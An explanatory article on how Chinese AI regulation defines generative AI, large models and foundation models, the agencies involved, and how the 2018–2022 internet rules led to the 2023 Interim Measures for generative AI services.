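# "Generative AI" and "large models" in Chinese AI regulation

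## The terms, the regulators and what each term singles out

In July 2023 China's central government issued the country's first binding rules for systems like ChatGPT, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures have been in force since 15 August 2023 and apply to "generative AI services", which use AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. In the same month, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Western universities, think tanks and AI companies, called for government oversight of a different category, "frontier AI", meaning models capable enough to threaten public safety. Western governments were adopting the same phrase, and the United Kingdom made frontier AI the subject of the Bletchley Park summit that November,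 which China attended.

Chinese industrial policy and the Chinese press used their own term, *da moxing* (大模型), or "large model". In 2023, all of these terms referred to more or less the same handful of chatbots. The differences between them matter for regulation because each term covers a different range of systems, and a rule does not apply to systems outside the range it defines.

### Four terms

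Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines "generative AI" (*shengchengshi rengong zhineng*, 生成式人工智能) technology by its output, as models and related techniques that can generate content, regardless of their size, cost or skill. The Chinese rules apply only if somebody also offers the output to the public as a service.

"Foundation model" (*jichu moxing*, 基础模型) describes a model by how people build and use it. A developer trains the model once, on broad data, and others adapt it to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the English term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), choosing "foundation" to stress the models' "critically central yet incomplete character". They worried that every adapted model inherits the foundation model's defects.

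"Large model" refers to nearly the same systems but is named for their size. *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a Chinese survey by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), defines it technically as a deep neural network that has a large number of parameters (the numerical values that a network adjusts as it learns) and is pre-trained on large unlabelled datasets. The survey does not specify how many parameters count as large.

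Anderljung and colleagues reserve "frontier AI" (in Chinese *qianyan*, 前沿, AI) for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include letting a non-expert design and synthesise a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control. Policy writers usually group such outcomes under "catastrophic risk", and use "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The definition includes "could" because many of the safeguards that the paper proposes, such as risk assessment before release, have to apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

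On these definitions, frontier models are a minority of foundation models. Generative AI overlaps with both categories. A program that only composes music, for example, is generative but too narrow to be a foundation model. A narrow model that searches for toxic molecules may be dangerous, but Anderljung and colleagues don't count it as a frontier model because they think more targeted laws suit it better. They also avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the European Union's draft AI Act had already given it a specific meaning.

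### What each line catches

Dangerous abilities are much harder for an official to detect than a public chatbot on a website, and harder still to predict before training ends. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was not precise enough for a regulation, and suggested a first filter based on whether a model's training used more than some very large amount of computing power. The EU's AI Act later set such a threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

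Suppose one company trains a highly capable model and lets only its own staff use it, while another company runs a small chatbot on a public website.

| Way of drawing the line | Unreleased laboratory model | Small public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI service: content offered to the public | Outside | Inside |
| Large model: size | Inside | Unclear, as no fixed size applies |
| Foundation model: broad training, many uses | Inside | Only the model underneath, if its training was broad |
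| Training compute above 10^25 operations | Inside, if the training run passed the figure | Outside |
| Frontier AI: possibly dangerous abilities | Inside | Outside |

The first row follows from Article 2 of the Interim Measures, which exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without providing it to the mainland public. But Article 22 also counts offering a model through a programming interface as providing a service, so the laboratory's owner would lose the exemption by selling the public access that way. Once a company is a provider, Article 7 sets requirements for the data used in the model's pre-training and later tuning. A model that is never offered to the public does not trigger these duties, however capable it is.

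The frontier definition has the opposite gap, since it leaves out a weak chatbot that tells schoolchildren falsehoods or leaks their personal data. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this and wanted frontier rules to be one part of a wider policy, with other measures for the harms of existing systems. A country could in principle adopt both approaches. In 2023 China had binding rules on generative AI services but none aimed specifically at frontier models.

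### How *da moxing* became the usual word

The Chinese term is older than ChatGPT. Its most active early promoter was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit laboratory founded in November 2018 whose sponsors include the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government. BAAI presented a set of models called WuDao in March 2021 and a larger version, WuDao 2.0, in June. In *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, a report on the launch for the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Hua (2021) gave the larger version's size as 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times that of OpenAI's GPT-3. BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, told the audience that "large model plus large compute" was a feasible route to artificial general intelligence. He compared a large model to a power station, with data as the fuel, and predicted a grid that would deliver intelligence to every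 application in the economy.

That October, Science and Technology Daily's *同一模型完成多场景任务 人工智能大模型或加速技术落地* explained that researchers in China used *da moxing* for what Stanford's scholars had newly named foundation models. BAAI's director, Huang Tiejun, contrasted the large model with the "small model" of the previous decade, which engineers had trained by hand for a single purpose and had to retrain for the next. The article described the change with a pun, from *da lian moxing* (everybody smelting models) to *lian da moxing* (smelting large models), which echoes the backyard steel furnaces of the Great Leap Forward. Its argument was economic throughout. Small firms could rent a large model's abilities instead of hiring scarce AI engineers.

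In 2022, the BAAI survey by Yuan and colleagues made the same equation in an academic text, stating that the foundation model "is called Big Model in the Chinese context". It also repeats much of what Huang and Zhang had told the newspaper, including Zhang's comparison with the electricity supply. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, the first detailed English-language study of these systems, recount that the 200-page survey, with nearly a hundred co-authors, was found to contain more than ten plagiarised sections. They presume that BAAI meant it as an answer to the Stanford report. The plagiarism weakens the survey less as evidence of Chinese researchers' terminology than as scholarship, because the newspaper had recorded the same equivalence half a year earlier.

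Ding and Xiao examined 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories. They treat the term "large-scale pre-trained model" as similar to "foundation model". Their label covers models of very different sizes, from BaGuaLu, with 14.5 trillion parameters, to ConSERT, a language model with 345 million parameters that took a few minutes to train on a single chip. The largest training run for which they give a figure, that of Inspur's Yuan 1.0, used about 4 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twenty-fifth of the EU's later threshold.

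Ding and Xiao also disputed the most famous figure of the period, the 1.75 trillion parameters attributed to WuDao 2.0. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* presented WuDao as the largest natural-language model in the world. According to Ding and Xiao, WuDao 2.0 was a series of separate models for text, images and other tasks, and no paper clearly describes one with 1.75 trillion parameters. The language model in the series came in versions with 11 billion and 198 billion parameters. Size was partly a matter of national prestige, which may help explain why the term "large model" caught on.

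### The regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data, and it leads on AI. It did not issue the 2023 rules alone. The Library of Congress (2023), in *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*, noted that six other central bodies joined it, and three of them matter most for what follows:

- The National Development and Reform Commission is the planning ministry. It draws up economic plans and steers public investment.
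- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after manufacturing, telecoms and software, and writes much of the industrial policy for AI.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds and directs research, and is the ministry behind BAAI.

The others were the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. Under Article 16 of the Interim Measures, each department supervises generative AI within its own field, so the CAC leads but has never been the only regulator.

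Much of the technical detail comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which works under the CAC's guidance and writes the standards for AI security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls it China's most influential AI standards body. National standards appear under the names of two other agencies, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, so TC260's work often carries their names on the cover.

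### Large models and foundation models in official documents

The terms do not divide neatly into Chinese ones ("generative AI" and "large model") and Western ones ("foundation model" and "frontier AI"). Article 7 of the Interim Measures, China's basic regulation for chatbots, requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources. The Chinese original, in a copy posted in 2024 as *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, uses *jichu moxing* ("foundation model") there and does not use *da moxing* ("large model") anywhere.

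"Large model" appears mainly in industrial policy. One example is the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), which the city's planning, industry and science authorities wrote together. It calls for large models in classrooms, hospitals, courts, banks and the power grid. By the end of 2025 the city wanted three to five advanced foundation model products, 100 "industry large model" products and 1,000 success stories. In the plan, a foundation model is the general base on which companies train an industry large model for one trade, though in places the plan combines the terms as "large foundation models". For its flagship projects the city offered to pay part of the investment, up to 50 million yuan. Because the city uses "large model" for something it wants to build and subsidise, it has little need to define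 the term by a danger threshold.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also uses the industrial term "large model" when it writes about deploying AI, but it uses different vocabulary for legal obligations. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which it issued with the planning ministry in October 2025, cover the adoption of AI by government offices. They list 13 uses, from drafting documents to early warning of disasters, and state that county governments should in principle share the models of the level above them rather than build their own. For general tasks such as answering citizens' questions, offices should adopt only models that have been through filing (*bei'an*, 备案), the procedure by which a provider puts its generative AI service on record with the CAC. The guidelines use "large model" nearly throughout, but where they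 turn to legal duties they refer back to the Interim Measures, and the phrase "foundational models from lawful sources" reappears.

Standards bodies also use *da moxing* as a formal term. It appears in the title of a national series from February 2025, which includes the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025), on testing. The national guide to AI industry standards, in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the industry into four layers and names large models as the typical product of the "model layer", which sits between the software frameworks and the applications. The term has no settled English translation, and the Internet Society of China, an industry association, translated it in two ways in 2025. Its *政务大模型通用技术与应用支撑能力要求* (2025), a standard for government models, uses "large-scale model"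 and ties the definition to training on large amounts of data. Its *Guidelines for compliance management for general-purpose foundational model of artificial intelligence* (2025) uses "foundational model" where the Chinese title has *tongyong da moxing* (通用大模型), "general-purpose large model". Anyone who compares Chinese and Western policy from English titles alone will therefore find differences and similarities that come from the translation.

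Even "frontier AI" has since entered Chinese-led work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Its writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions, with a Cambridge researcher among its three leaders and contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. The report defines frontier AI by capability and expressly sets no threshold for parameters or training compute. Its definition is wider than the 2023 one by Anderljung and colleagues because it includes models that lead in a specialised field, as well as the agents and robots that developers build on frontier models. It would also cover the unreleased laboratory model. However, the report is not binding and states that it does not represent any country's position.

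### *Anquan*, safety and security

*Anquan* (安全), which appears in almost every Chinese document on AI, is also hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". The English translation of the government-use guidelines explains that "safety" refers to protection from accidental harm and "security" to protection from deliberate harm, and it uses either or both at the translators' discretion. This choice affects how the Interim Measures read in English. The standard translation uses "security" in Article 3, which puts equal weight on development and *anquan*, "safe" in Article 13, which asks providers for an *anquan* and stable service, and "security" in Article 17, which requires some providers to carry out an *anquan* assessment.

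The word also covers the control of information. Beijing's 2024 plan includes a "content security" project, in which large models automatically review text, images, audio and video, and assigns the work to the city's cyberspace office and police. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may therefore mean a chatbot's political statements, a hacker's attack on a model, or a system that escapes human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in a study of Chinese views on catastrophic risk, found that this ambiguity often obscures which kind of extreme risk a text is about. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally, however the word is translated. Translation problems and real disagreements are easy to confuse, because a loose translation can hide a disagreement or suggest one that doesn't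 exist.

The title of TC260's main standard for chatbots can be translated with either "security" or "safety". The official English title is *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), while CSET translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025).

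## 2018 to 2022: the internet rules that came first

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, China already had the security assessment and the filing procedure that generative AI services still have to complete. The CAC had developed them over the previous five years to deal with chat rooms, news apps and face-swapping videos. Both depend mainly on whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" (*yulun shuxing huozhe shehui dongyuan nengli*, 舆论属性或者社会动员能力).

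### A test written for chat rooms

An early form of the test appeared in October 2017 in rules for online news, translated by DigiChina, a Stanford project that publishes Chinese technology law in English, as *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017). A news provider that wanted to add a new technology first had to assess the risks itself, including the technology's power to sway opinion and mobilise people. It then had to ask the CAC or a provincial office for an official assessment, which could take 45 working days. If officials found risks that the provider had not dealt with, it could not use the technology until it had fixed them.

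In November 2018 the CAC extended the test from news to almost any service on which people talk to each other. Article 2 of the new regulation, translated in DigiChina's *Translation: New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short video, live streaming and mini-apps. It sets no minimum number of users, and it also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or could move people to take part in a particular activity.

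The procedure became lighter as the coverage grew. A company could now carry out the assessment itself or hire someone to do it, and it sent the report to the local cyberspace office and the police. It had to complete both steps before launching a service that met the test or adding a technology that greatly changed the service's influence. A marked rise in users, the spread of illegal content or a written order from officials also triggered an assessment, with the report due within 30 working days. Officials reviewed the report on paper and could inspect the company's premises or order it to repeat the assessment.

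Most of the required assessment was about the company's users. It covered identity checks, activity logs, the handling of illegal posts and nicknames, complaints procedures, and arrangements for helping regulators, police and state security. One item was "the risk of losing control over social mobilization", by which the CAC meant control over crowds, not AI systems.

China Media Project argued at the time that the regulation came from a fear that communication technologies might overwhelm the government. Services such as Weibo and WeChat had repeatedly forced the leadership to react after the event, and it now wanted to prepare for such shocks. The triggers support this reading, since new technology or fast growth requires a new assessment even if nobody has posted anything illegal. The foreword to DigiChina's translation also says that the regulation did not add restrictions on what people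 could post.

The CAC applied the duty to AI-made media in March 2021. Clubhouse, an American audio-chat app, was briefly accessible in China, and users discussed the Xinjiang detention camps and Hong Kong independence on it before the authorities blocked it in February. Chinese companies then rushed out copies of the app, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail, *China regulators held talks with Alibaba, Tencent, nine others on ‘deepfake’ tech* (2021). Avatarify, a face-swapping app, went viral in the same weeks. Global Times' *Chinese regulator summons major internet platforms for talks on content authenticity* (2021) reported that it was removed from Apple's Chinese app store on 2 March.

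The CAC and the police summoned 11 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, because their audio and deepfake apps had not gone through the security assessment, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens security assessment of voice software, apps involving 'deepfake' tech* (2021). The 2018 regulation covered deepfakes without amendment because it applied to what a service allowed people to do, whatever technology it used.

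### News feeds, couriers and the algorithm filing

The rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of a dispute over whether a news app needs an editor. ByteDance's Jinri Toutiao used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine *Caijing* that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not instil values in its users. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied the same month that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

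Matt Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment study, is the fullest account of this history. Sheehan started from the finished rules and traced their terms and clauses back through state media, official documents and conversations with advisers. He accepts that Toutiao had real problems with vulgar content and misleading medical advertisements. But he thinks the Party was mainly concerned that Toutiao let an algorithm choose which stories to feature, when the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that choice.

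The CAC had plenty of experience controlling content but limited technical expertise. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body led in practice by a think tank under the industry ministry, to set up a committee on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the automatic detection of illegal content. The committee held workshops with academics and platform companies, and drafted industry pledges and technical requirements. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the issues that needed regulation, which Sheehan counts as a success for the CAC's efforts to put them on the agenda.

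Sheehan also describes how the CAC drafts rules. One of its bureaus writes the text, sometimes after consulting more than a hundred outside experts, a few of whom may write parts of it. Other bureaus and then other ministries comment before the CAC publishes a draft, and the ministries comment again before the final version. The final version of the algorithm rules, for example, added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour. The market regulator co-signed that version but not the draft, and Sheehan thinks it probably asked for the ban.

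Journalists and sociologists also contributed to the rules. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", an exposé of food delivery that drew on years of research by Chinese labour sociologists. It described couriers running red lights to meet delivery times set by the platforms' algorithms, and it caused a national outcry. Article 20 of the final rules requires platforms to protect the pay and rest of workers dispatched by algorithm. Advisers who had worked on the rules told Sheehan that the exposé and the outcry had prompted this clause, so the evidence of outside influence is unusually direct.

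The rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and bind anyone who uses such algorithms to provide an internet information service in mainland China. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and must prominently display content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and lists of popular searches. The rules don't use the words "artificial intelligence", but Article 2 lists five types of algorithm, starting with "generative or synthetic" (DigiChina, *Translation: Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). The rules were designed for news feeds, but this definition meant they also covered software that writes text or makes pictures.

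The most important new duty was the algorithm filing, which uses the 2018 test. TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China’s new algorithm rules take effect* (2022) reported that the CAC issued a notice about services that can influence public opinion the day before the rules took effect. Within ten working days of starting such a service, the provider must submit its name, the service's form and field, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it proposes to publish. If the papers are complete, the authorities must accept the filing within 30 working days and issue a number, which the provider displays. A provider that refuses to file after a warning faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

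Article 27 requires services that meet the test to carry out a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations", which leaves the 2018 procedure in place. The self-assessment report in the filing extended the assessment to the algorithm itself. In a user manual that Sheehan examined, the CAC asks companies to list the datasets used to train the algorithm and to state whether its input includes biometric data. He thinks the report was probably modelled on the 2018 assessment.

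Sheehan found two possible sources for the idea of filing algorithms. In 2016 the law scholar Liu Deliang called for a register that would include Baidu's search algorithm, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through a Baidu advertisement. Later, an expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms. New York's directory covers algorithms used by public agencies and helps citizens oversee their government, while the Chinese system covers private companies and gives the state far more information than the public. The Chinese system did not immediately make officials experts, and Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance's representatives had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors.

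### From deepfakes to deep synthesis

The deep synthesis rules began with a viral video from February 2019, in which an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" put the television actress Yang Mi's face on another actress in a clip from a 1994 drama. Two months later a subcommittee of the legislature proposed banning the use of information technology to fabricate a person's likeness. In August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. In November the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video that banned fake news made with deep learning and required labels on false recordings.

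Sheehan considers the November rules a hurried response to Zao. In the CAC's answers to reporters that December, an official gave the broader reason that deepfakes could amplify the existing risks of illegal content and threaten political security and social stability.

Until then the usual Chinese term had been *shendu weizao* (深度伪造), "deep forgery". In May 2020 the Tencent Research Institute, the policy think tank of the company that owns WeChat, published a report arguing that this was an unscientific name for AI-made content in general. The report proposed "deep synthesis" (*shendu hecheng*, 深度合成) instead, described the technology's uses in entertainment, education and health care, and urged governments not to rush into regulation. Sheehan found no earlier use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media. The CAC put the term in the title of its draft rules in January 2022.

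The final rules were signed on 25 November 2022 and took effect on 10 January 2023. They define deep synthesis by what it produces, as the Interim Measures later did for generative AI. Article 23 covers the use of generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Its examples include question-and-answer dialogue, music, face swapping and image enhancement, according to the English text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022).

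Tencent's choice of words may partly explain this broad definition. Its term covers harmless synthetic content as well as forgeries, so a rule that used it would naturally cover both, and Sheehan suggests that Tencent's report may have backfired in this way. However, he could not establish how the term reached the drafters, who may have planned a broad rule anyway.

The CAC's explanatory note, reproduced in Chinese in DigiChina's *Translation: Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), suggests a further reason. Earlier rules had covered generative algorithms and AI-made audio and video separately, and the CAC wanted a single set with clearer duties. The harms it listed (illegal information, defamation and fraud by impersonation) all come from the finished text or recording, so a definition based on output suited the purpose. The note also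 mentions visits to companies and universities and a series of expert seminars, which fits Sheehan's description of the drafting process.

The rules bind the companies that offer deep synthesis services and the "technical supporters" that supply them with technology. The draft treated both as providers, while the final version separates them and requires both to file. Users must not make or spread prohibited content. Providers must verify users' identities, review what users type and what the system generates, and protect their training data. If a tool edits faces or voices, providers must remind users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is edited.

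Providers must also add a technical mark to everything users generate or edit. If the content could mislead the public, as with cloned voices, swapped faces and chatbots that imitate people, they must also add a conspicuous label. Nobody may remove the mark or the label. The recommendation rules had already required platforms to label any unmarked synthetic content they found before passing it on, but the new rules placed the main duty on the service that made the content.

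The deep synthesis rules require a security assessment in two articles. Article 20 repeats the 2018 test for new products and functions. Article 15 requires an assessment of any tool that can generate or edit faces and voices, or objects and scenes that might affect national security or the nation's image, whether or not the tool meets the public-opinion test. Article 15 also covers technical supporters, so a company that only sold a face-editing model to other companies now had to assess it. App stores must check that an app has its assessment and filing, and remove it if it breaks the rules. In July 2023, according to the law firm Han Kun, one major store cited the deep synthesis rules when it removed nearly 100 apps that offered access to ChatGPT.

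### What remained open

By the end of 2022 China had a way to supervise AI-made content, but its central test was vague. The law firm Guantao advises clients to read the test broadly, because almost any service that provides information to the public may qualify. The status of the filing was also unclear. Formally it was a record, and the algorithm rules allowed officials to reject it only if documents were missing. Liu Tianlong (2025), a legal scholar at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, finds that the filing's legal nature is still disputed, its required contents are poorly defined, and the system for publishing information is inadequate.

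None of the rules set a pass mark, such as a minimum share of a chatbot's answers that had to be acceptable. They required companies to keep training data secure but barely addressed its content. A laboratory that used its model only internally had nothing to file, as was also the case under the later Interim Measures. Providers had to block illegal information, but no clause required them to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

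OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the ministers signed the deep synthesis rules. The clause on question-and-answer dialogue already covered ChatGPT, but Sheehan notes that the drafters had not anticipated how capable or popular such systems would be. Regulators soon decided they needed new rules, and in the Interim Measures they kept both the security assessment and the algorithm filing.

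## April to August 2023: the rules for generative AI services

The CAC published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT and three months after the deep synthesis rules took effect. *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services* (Ye, 2023), a Reuters report from the same day, led with the requirement that companies submit a security assessment before opening a service to the public. In *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a DigiChina forum on the draft, the analyst Paul Triolo said that more than 20 Chinese companies and organisations already faced the problem of keeping generative AI systems politically acceptable.

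*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) gives reasons why the CAC drafted new rules instead of leaving chatbots to the deep synthesis rules. Labels are much less useful on a chatbot's answers than on a fake video, and the deep synthesis rules applied only to services provided over the internet, which left out generative AI that runs offline. The new draft also made training data one of its main subjects.

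The comment period closed on 10 May. The CAC approved its final text at an internal meeting on 23 May, the heads of seven central bodies signed it on 10 July, and the CAC published it on 13 July.

### What changed between April and July

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated the April draft and reproduced the Chinese original. The law firm Zhong Lun printed the two Chinese texts side by side. The main differences are these, with article numbers in brackets:

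| Subject | CAC draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | The CAC alone | The CAC and six others |
| Scope | Services to the mainland public; unclear on research and internal use (2) | Services to the mainland public; research and internal use exempt (2) |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" (4) | Provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (4) |
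| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (7) | Provider takes effective measures to improve them (7) |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat (15) | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline (14) |
| Assessment and filing | Every service offered to the public (6) | Services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity (17) |
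| Real-name registration | Required (9) | No clause; provider signs an agreement with registered users (9) |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Provider protects all users (10) | Provider protects minors (10) |
| Profiling users from their input | Banned (11) | No specific ban (11) |
| Services from abroad | No specific clause | CAC can have them blocked (20) |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Up to termination of the service, with fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (20) | Up to suspension of the service, with no fines (21) |

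Nearly all of these changes helped companies, though some were smaller than they look. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead*, a law firm's note on the final text, points out that regulators can still impose financial penalties under other legislation, even though the fines were dropped. Dropping real-name registration also changed less than it seems to, since the deep synthesis rules already required providers to verify users' identities.

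The change in scope is harder to judge because English readers may have misunderstood the draft. In the translation by Huang and colleagues, Article 2 covers "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and, separately, services to the public. Helen Toner, one of the translators and then a member of OpenAI's board, told the DigiChina forum that it would be unusual to hold researchers to such standards. She also noticed that the later articles bind only providers. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng (2023) call the translation misleading and read the Chinese sentence as covering only people who serve the public by developing or using generative AI products.

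The Chinese grammar supports Sun and Zeng's reading, so the draft probably already excluded laboratories that offered no public service, and the July text made that exemption explicit. In *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, a legal study of the measures, Zou and Zhang (2025) describe the draft's scope as much wider than the final one. That seems more accurate for companies' internal use than for research. The draft never defined "the public", and Sun and Zeng had asked whether a service licensed to a single company for its own staff would count as a public service.

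The change on accuracy was more substantial. Kimball Chen, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, objected that language models learn patterns in text and have no built-in way to tell what is true, and that the draft did not explain whether an incomplete answer would count as accurate. Toner expected the training data clause to make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble datasets as large as their competitors'. In July the drafters replaced the guarantee with a duty to make an effort. Sun and Zeng describe this as a move from obligations of outcome to obligations of conduct in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. A provider whose chatbot invented a court case would have violated the April wording, but does not automatically violate the July rules.

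Article 14 of the final text requires providers to stop, block and remove illegal content, and to correct the problem through "model optimisation training and other measures". Only the three-month deadline for retraining was dropped, so Sun and Zeng overstate the change when they write that providers need only stop, block and remove the content. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* describes the change correctly, and adds that a fixed deadline would have been especially hard on open-source developers and on companies still supporting older models. Article 14 also requires providers to report illegal content to the authorities, which the draft did not.

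The final rules narrowed the assessment duty. The draft had applied it to every generative AI service offered to the public, treating them all as able to sway public opinion. According to Sun and Zeng, seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting the duty to services that have that ability, and Article 17 now does so. The benefit to a company depends on how broadly officials interpret that ability.

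The definition of generative AI also changed. In April it meant technologies that produce content "based on algorithms, models, or rules", which would have covered a simple program that fills in a weather report from a template. In July it became "models and related technologies" that can generate content. The drafters removed "code" from the list of outputs, but the list still ends with "and other content", so coding assistants presumably remain covered. Article 7 also has a new reference to foundation models. They thus entered Chinese regulation as something a service provider has to obtain legally, and no article regulates them in their own right.

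### The final text

The Interim Measures have 24 articles, and most of the duties in them fall on the providers of generative AI services.

Article 4 contains the rules on content, and it binds users as well as providers. Both must uphold the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of twelve ideals, among them prosperity, harmony and patriotism. They must not generate content that laws and regulations prohibit, such as:

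- incitement to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country;
- content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image;
- the promotion of terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred;
- violence and pornography;
- false and harmful information.

The April draft had prohibited "false information" without the word "harmful", along with anything that might disturb the economic or social order. It had also required generated content to "reflect" the core values, a requirement poorly suited to content such as recipes or spreadsheet formulas. The July text drops that requirement, so an answer can arguably comply by containing nothing prohibited.

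The rest of Article 4 deals with discrimination, intellectual property, competition, personal rights and transparency. The final Chinese text removed "race" (*zhongzu*) from the draft's list of forbidden grounds of discrimination and added health, but the standard English translation still includes race.

Article 7 requires providers to use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and improve data quality. Under Article 8, providers whose developers use people to label data must write clear rules for them, train them and check samples of their work. Article 19 requires providers to explain to inspectors the sources, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and to give them the necessary technical and data support. Sun and Zeng read this as a duty to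 hand over the data and algorithms themselves, which goes somewhat further than the wording. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

If a provider finds a user doing something illegal with the service, Article 14 requires it to warn the user, limit the functions available to them, or suspend or terminate their access. It must also keep records and inform the authorities. Providers must label images and video under the deep synthesis rules, state who the service is for, and run a complaints procedure.

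The draft based the security assessment on the 2018 regulation. Article 17 of the final text refers only to "relevant state provisions", which left room for an assessment designed for generative AI.

The Interim Measures set no threshold for parameter count, training compute or capability, so a small chatbot and the most capable model in the country have the same duties if both serve the public and meet the test in Article 17. Article 3 provides for supervision "by category and grade", and Article 16 requires the responsible departments to write rules for this, but neither article specifies any grades. Providers have no express duty to find out whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The draft came closest, listing writing malicious software among the abuses for which a provider must cut off a user, but the July text mentions only "illegal activities".

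The rules also place no duty on a developer who never offers a model to the public, since only developers who plan to serve the public have to do anything before launch. In official answers to reporters, the government said that the rules govern generative AI services. It listed the problems as the spread of false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination.

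### Four cases

A Chinese start-up that opens a chatbot to anyone with a phone number is a provider, so all the duties above apply to it. It must complete the assessment and the filing, because it would be hard to argue that a general chatbot has no capacity to influence opinion. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed algorithm filings and received approval to offer services to the public by 4 September 2023, within three weeks of the measures taking effect. It was unclear whether all of them had been obliged to file.

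The rules are less clear if the start-up has no model of its own and pays to use a larger company's. The larger company may also be a provider, because it sells access through a programming interface (API). Chambers' *A Quick Glance at China's First Regulatory Endeavour on Generative AI* notes that when a model developer and a specialist company build a service together, the measures do not specify which of them must file and carry out the assessment.

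A bank that gives its staff a tool for summarising loan applications is exempt under Article 2, because it uses generative AI without offering it to the public. Lawyers at Han Kun wrote that this exemption relieved many companies that wanted to connect such services to their own systems to improve efficiency. The supplier of the bank's model probably benefits too. Sun and Zeng mention an expert opinion, published on the CAC's WeChat account, that supports both internal use and the supply of generative AI between organisations like the bank. The exemption covers only the Interim Measures, so the bank still has to follow the laws on personal information and data security. It would lose the exemption if it put the same tool into its app for customers.

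The third case is a laboratory that trains a model far more capable than any on the market and keeps it for research. The Interim Measures do not apply, and Han Kun's lawyers thought this greatly reduced the burden on model development. These rules don't require the laboratory to tell the CAC that the model exists, test it, or protect it from theft. Only a laboratory that expects to release its model has a reason to choose its training data with Article 7 in mind. It is less clear whether the Measures apply if the laboratory publishes the model for others to download. Sun and Zeng had asked whether the draft covered open-source models, and the final text does not mention them.

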